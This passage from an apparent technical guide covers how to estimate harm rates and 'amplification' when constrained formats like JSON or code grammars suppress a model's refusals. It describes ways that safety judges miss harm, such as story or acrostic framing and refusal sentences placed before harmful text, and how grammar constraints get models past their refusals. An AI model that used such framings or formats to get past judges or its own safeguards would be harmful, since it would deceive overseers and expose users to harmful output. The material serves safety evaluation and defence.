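A judge that makes more mistakes in one format can make amplification appear where there is none. Suppose one answer in 10,000 is harmful in both prose and JSON. The judge wrongly flags one harmless prose answer in 10,000, but one harmless JSON answer in 100. The measured rates are about 0.0002 and 0.0101, so the amplification factor appears to be about 50 when it is really 1.

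Amplification can be hidden when the judge misses harmful completions, though the effect is limited. If the judge catches 90% of harmful prose and 30% of harmful code, the measured amplification factor is a third of the true one. Catch rates on code can be that low. *Poly-Guard* (2025) tested moderation tools on requests together with the model's responses, and found that LLM Guard caught 29.7% of the insecure-code cases and Azure Content Safety caught none.

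An answer's style can affect a judge's accuracy even when the content stays the same. *Know Thy Judge* (2025) used a language model to rewrite answers as stories, news reports or bullet points. Judges missed a larger share of harmful answers written as stories, by up to 24 percentage points, while bullet points slightly improved accuracy. In *Who Judges the Judges?*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested seven judges on answers to disguised Chinese requests. All seven caught less harm when the disguise was an acrostic.

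In *Style Over Substance*, Zhou, Ye and colleagues (2026) isolated the effect of framing by adding fixed sentences to 600 otherwise unchanged answers. Placing a refusal before a harmful answer made GPT-4o-mini change 19.9% of its correct "unsafe" verdicts to "safe", but Claude Haiku 4.5 changed only 0.4%. A stricter grading prompt cut GPT-4o-mini's figure to 1.7%. The moderation model gpt-oss-safeguard-20b changed no more verdicts than it did when it graded the same answer twice.

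A schema with no room for an opening sentence removes this kind of framing, so a judge may catch harm in JSON that it would miss in prose. Even if the judge missed 19.9% of harmful prose answers, the factor would be inflated by only about a quarter. Zhou and colleagues also suggest that judges are most reliable on code-like content, because neither of the two weakest judges changed its verdict on any malware answer. GPT-4o-mini had only 17 malware answers, so the true rate of changed verdicts could be as high as 16%.

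The judge's instructions also need to stay fixed. In *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (2026), different prompts for the same judge gave one model, DeepSeek V3, harm rates ranging from 13.3% to 37.5%.

### Correcting for the judge

Let s be the share of harmful answers that the judge flags, and f the share of harmless answers that it flags. If the true harm rate is θ, then

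flagged share = s · θ + f · (1 − θ)

Solving for θ gives the Rogan–Gladen estimator:

θ = (flagged share − f) / (s − f)

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies this to language-model judges and estimates s and f from human-labelled answers. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the result is unstable when s and f are close together. Using one set of labels for several models also assumes that the judge has the same error rates on all of them. Using one set for both prose and JSON would make the same assumption about the two formats, so an evaluator should estimate s and f separately for each.

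The formula works well for common harm but is impractical for rare harm. In the opening example, θ is 0.00001 and f is 0.001. Estimating θ to within 10% would require knowing f to within 0.000001, which would take about a billion labelled harmless answers.

It takes much less work for people to reread everything the judge flags. In a million draws, that means about 1,010 answers, ten of which are harmful. If that is too many, they can reread a random sample and multiply the flagged rate by the share of the sample that is harmful, much as *A Coin Flip for Safety* corrects attack success rates. With weighted draws, they should start with the answers that have the largest weights.

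Rereading flagged answers doesn't find the harmful answers that the judge missed. To account for those, the evaluator can collect harmful answers from a less safe version of the model, in both formats, and have people label them. The share of these harmful answers that the judge flags estimates s, and the evaluator then divides the corrected rate by s.

The judge's sensitivity, s, matters most when the judge flags nothing. *Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of a judge that caught about a fifth of the problem patterns in an agent's conversations, calls a near-zero flagged rate uninformative. But if s is known, a run of n answers with no flags still gives an upper limit on the harm rate of about 3/(s · n). If s is 0.2 and none of 10,000 answers are flagged, the limit is 0.0015, compared with 0.0003 for a perfect judge.

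### Checks to run, in order

The table gives the direction of the main errors. All but the last can affect every estimator.

| Error | Harm rate | Amplification factor |
|---|---|---|
| The judge flags harmless answers equally in both formats | Too high | Too low if the constraint raises harm |
| The judge misses harm equally in both formats | Too low | Unchanged |
| The judge flags harmless answers only under the constraint | Constrained rate too high | Too high |
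| The judge misses harm only under the constraint | Constrained rate too low | Too low |
| The free-text draws miss a kind of harm | Free-text rate too low | Too high |
| The constrained draws miss a kind of harm | Constrained rate too low | Too low |
| Recorded token probabilities are wrong | Either direction | Either direction |

An evaluator can catch many of these errors with five checks:

1. **Reproduce a probability large enough to count.** Find a paraphrase of the request with a harm rate near one in 1,000, and compare the estimator with 100,000 plain draws, which have a relative error of about 10%. A method that fails here will not work at one in a million. Passing is weaker evidence, because rarer harm may take other forms.
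2. **Compare two unlike estimators.** A large gap between importance sampling and extrapolation, for example, is a warning. Some results are also impossible. The estimate of P(H) should not fall clearly below the estimate of P(H and C), or below a lower bound from a tree search.
3. **Inspect the largest weights.** Calculate how much of the estimate comes from the largest single draw, and read that draw. In the mislabelled run above, one refusal supplies 95% of the total. If the answer really is harmful, the estimate still rests on one draw and needs more.
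4. **Repeat with new seeds.** Rerun the whole procedure, including the choice of proposal. If the results differ by more than their intervals allow, the intervals are too narrow.
5. **Confirm that the recorded probabilities match the serving software.** Draw 10,000 answers and count the first tokens. A token with a recorded probability of 0.2 should appear about 2,000 times, give or take 80.

Estimates can agree closely across seeds and still be wrong. When Parulekar and Liu repeated their splitting method five times per token, the typical spread between runs was at most 0.1 orders of magnitude, but the errors varied between tokens by 0.7 to 3.1 orders of magnitude. Comparing runs alone would have missed nearly all of the error.

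The last check matters because small discrepancies multiply. If the software records each token's probability under the target as 1% too low, the weight of a 200-token answer is too low by a factor of about 7.5. Another test is to average the weights of all the draws, harmful or not. If a free-text proposal can produce everything the target can, this average should be close to 1, as in the example with two kinds of answer (0.5 × 0.0002 + 0.5 × 2). An average far from 1 points to wrong probabilities or too few draws.

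### An interval for the amplification factor

The amplification factor divides one uncertain rate by another, so it needs its own interval. If 40 of 1,000 constrained answers and 10 of 100,000 free-text answers are harmful, the rates are 0.04 and 0.0001, and the factor is 400.

Dividing the ends of the two separate 95% intervals gives a range of about 160 to 1,130. This is too wide, because the two estimates are unlikely to both be that far off in opposite directions. An interval of the form "400 plus or minus something" is also unsuitable, because with only three harmful free-text answers its lower end would be negative.

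Logarithms avoid both problems, since the logarithm of a ratio is a difference:

log(factor) = log(constrained rate) − log(free-text rate)

For independent samples, the squared errors of the two logarithms add up. The standard error of a natural logarithm is roughly the relative standard error of the rate itself. For k harmful answers and a harm rate of r, its square is (1 − r)/k. The calculation is:

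- Constrained: 0.96/40 = 0.024
- Free text: about 1/10 = 0.1
- Standard error of the log factor: √(0.024 + 0.1) = 0.352
- Multiplier for a 95% interval: e^(1.96 × 0.352), or about 2

The interval runs from 200 (400/2) to 800 (400 × 2). For a weighted estimate, the evaluator replaces 1/k with the estimate's squared relative standard error. The approximation is poor with fewer than about five harmful answers, and it fails when there are none.

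If both rates come from the same draws, their errors are not independent. In that case, the evaluator can resample the draws many times, recalculate the factor each time and use the middle 95% of the results as a confidence interval. When the factor covers many prompts, the evaluator should resample whole prompts.

Resampling can also account for uncertainty in the judge's error rates. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) does this for a model that decides whether two reviewers raised the same point. Each of its 10,000 rounds resamples the papers, draws new values for the model's sensitivity and specificity, and reapplies the Rogan–Gladen formula. For an amplification factor, each round would draw new values and correct the rate separately for each of the two formats. If the corrected free-text rate is zero or below in more than 2.5% of rounds, the factor has no finite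 upper limit, and the evaluator should report only the lower limit.

### Scoring estimators when errors have different costs

Choosing between estimators requires testing them on events with known probabilities and scoring their errors. Squared error is a poor score because an estimate of zero for a one-in-a-million event has almost no squared error. Scores based on ratios or logarithms become infinite when an estimate is zero, so a single run that returns zero can decide the comparison.

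Parulekar and Liu propose the Shifted-Power Bregman loss. For a true probability θ and an estimate g, it is

loss = ∫ (t − θ) · (t + ε)^(−α) dt, from t = θ to t = g

The integral runs from the truth to the estimate and adds up the distance from the truth. The factor (t + ε)^(−α) gives more weight to errors near zero. If ε were zero and α were 1 or more, an estimate of zero would make the loss infinite. A small positive ε caps the factor at ε^(−α), which keeps the loss finite. To compare events of different rarity, the score also multiplies each loss by θ^(α − 2), so that the same relative error gives about the same score for every event.

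The setting α determines which errors cost more. These are the losses for a tenfold error, ignoring the tiny effect of ε:

| α | Estimate ten times too high | Estimate ten times too low |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 2.96 | 2.96 |
| 2 | 1.40 | 6.70 |
| 3 | 0.41 | 40.5 |

A finite loss can still be very large. With the values of ε that Parulekar and Liu used, estimating zero for a one-in-a-million event gives a loss of about 1,070 at α = 1.5 and three million at α = 2.

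The choice of α explains the earlier reversal between splitting and activation extrapolation, because α = 2 gives Wu and Hilton's score, apart from the effect of ε. Splitting does badly at α = 2 because some of its estimates are far too low. The table shows the average losses.

| Model | Splitting, α = 1.5 | Extrapolation, α = 1.5 | Splitting, α = 2 | Extrapolation, α = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One layer | 17.3 | 67.3 | 670 | 7.9 |
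| Two layers | 50.8 | 53.7 | 20,500 | 2,017 |
| Four layers | 27.6 | 47.0 | 4,547 | 857 |

The ranking at α = 1.5 is less certain than it appears in the table because the rarest reference probabilities are each estimated from about four occurrences. When the team removed tokens with fewer than 20 occurrences, splitting no longer ranked first for every model.

Parulekar and Liu suggest α between 1.7 and 2.2 for overseeing a product, and between 3 and 6 for auditing catastrophic risks. The choice is harder for an amplification factor, because either underestimating the constrained rate or overestimating the free-text rate can hide amplification. Avoiding the first error calls for α above 1.5, and avoiding the second calls for α below 1.5. The evaluator may therefore prefer a different estimator for each condition, and should choose α before seeing the results.

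### Responding to high amplification

**Allowing a refusal within the format** is usually the simplest change. In the earlier two-branch example, allowing the blocked "error" field would cut the harm rate under masking from 0.9 to 0.0009, the same as in free text. The refusal has to be available at the point where the model would normally refuse, because a masking decoder cannot undo tokens it has already generated. OpenAI's and Anthropic's structured outputs already allow refusals that don't follow the schema, but the developer's program still has to detect them.

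*Preventing Another Tessa* (2025) describes another design, for health-related assistants. When the model recognises a harmful request, it returns an empty answer and sets an "is_safe" field to false. The program discards any answer whose safety verdict is negative or unreadable. The design depends on the model using the field correctly, and some models rarely refuse even when the format allows it.

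**Training safe behaviour in the format** Zhang and colleagues trained models to prefer a prose refusal over harmless code, and harmless code over harmful code. The harmless code consisted of ordinary programs unrelated to the request. The table gives average harm rates for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B on two sets of malicious requests.

| Training | Free text | With the code grammar | Amplification factor |
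|---|---|---|---|
| None added | 28.4% | 83.1% | 2.9 |
| Prose refusals | 5.4% | 77.4% | 14 |
| Prose refusals and harmless code | 2.1% | 5.6% | 2.7 |

Training on prose refusals made the model look much safer in free text but barely helped under the grammar. Adding harmless code reduced harm in both conditions.

The variety of the harmless code also matters. GPT-5 often responded to the grammar with `pass`, a Python statement that does nothing. When the team removed `pass` from the grammar, the harm rate on one benchmark rose from 55.5% to 70.3%. The models trained on varied code were more robust. No harm rate exceeded 12.6% when an attacker could revise the grammar up to ten times.

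The training made some models worse at ordinary programming tasks. Llama3-8B's average first-attempt success rate fell from 53.7% to 46.9%. A program that expects a real answer could also treat unrelated code as one, since nothing marks it as a refusal. The judge's ratings matched human ratings on 87 of 100 answers, which is accurate enough to detect a fall from 83% to 6% but not to measure a remaining rate of one in 1,000.

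Filtering outputs after generation can reduce the harm rate. A filter that catches 90% of harmful answers cuts the rate to a tenth, so a thousandfold amplification becomes a hundredfold one. A filter that catches 30% has little effect. *Preventing Another Tessa* recommends showing an answer only if it passes both a judge from a different model family than the one that wrote it and a search for forbidden words and numbers. Measuring the remaining harm requires a separate judge. Every remaining answer has already passed the filtering judge, so using that judge again would give a harm rate close to zero whatever the true rate.

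The developer can remove the constraint, either for all requests or only for those that look dangerous, by letting the model answer in free text and having another program extract the fields. The developer may also have to remove the format instructions, because asking for a format can suppress refusals even when the format isn't enforced.

### Measuring again after a change

The evaluator should make one change at a time and keep the prompts, judge and sampling settings the same. What to measure again depends on the change:

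- After a schema change, rerun the constrained condition and check the judge on the new kind of refusal. If the provider describes the schema to the model in an automatic system prompt, the prompt has changed as well, so the free-text condition needs a new run.
- After training, rerun both conditions. The old importance weights no longer apply, and the proposal needs a new pilot because the remaining harmful answers may be of a different kind.
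- After adding a filter, send the constrained draws through it and have people or a second judge label those that pass. Count blocked answers in the total to get the harm rate per request.
- After withdrawing the constraint, measure free text with the exact prompt that users' requests will now receive, and include any program that extracts fields from the answer.

If 3,000 new constrained draws contain no harmful answers, then by the rule of three the rate is now below about 0.001. Confirming a much lower rate usually calls for one of the rare-event estimators.

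The factor can mislead on its own, so the harm rates belong in the report with it. For Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, training on prose refusals lowered harm in both conditions, but the factor rose from 2.9 to 14. Adding harmless code returned the factor to about its starting value, even though constrained harm was then 15 times rarer than before any training.
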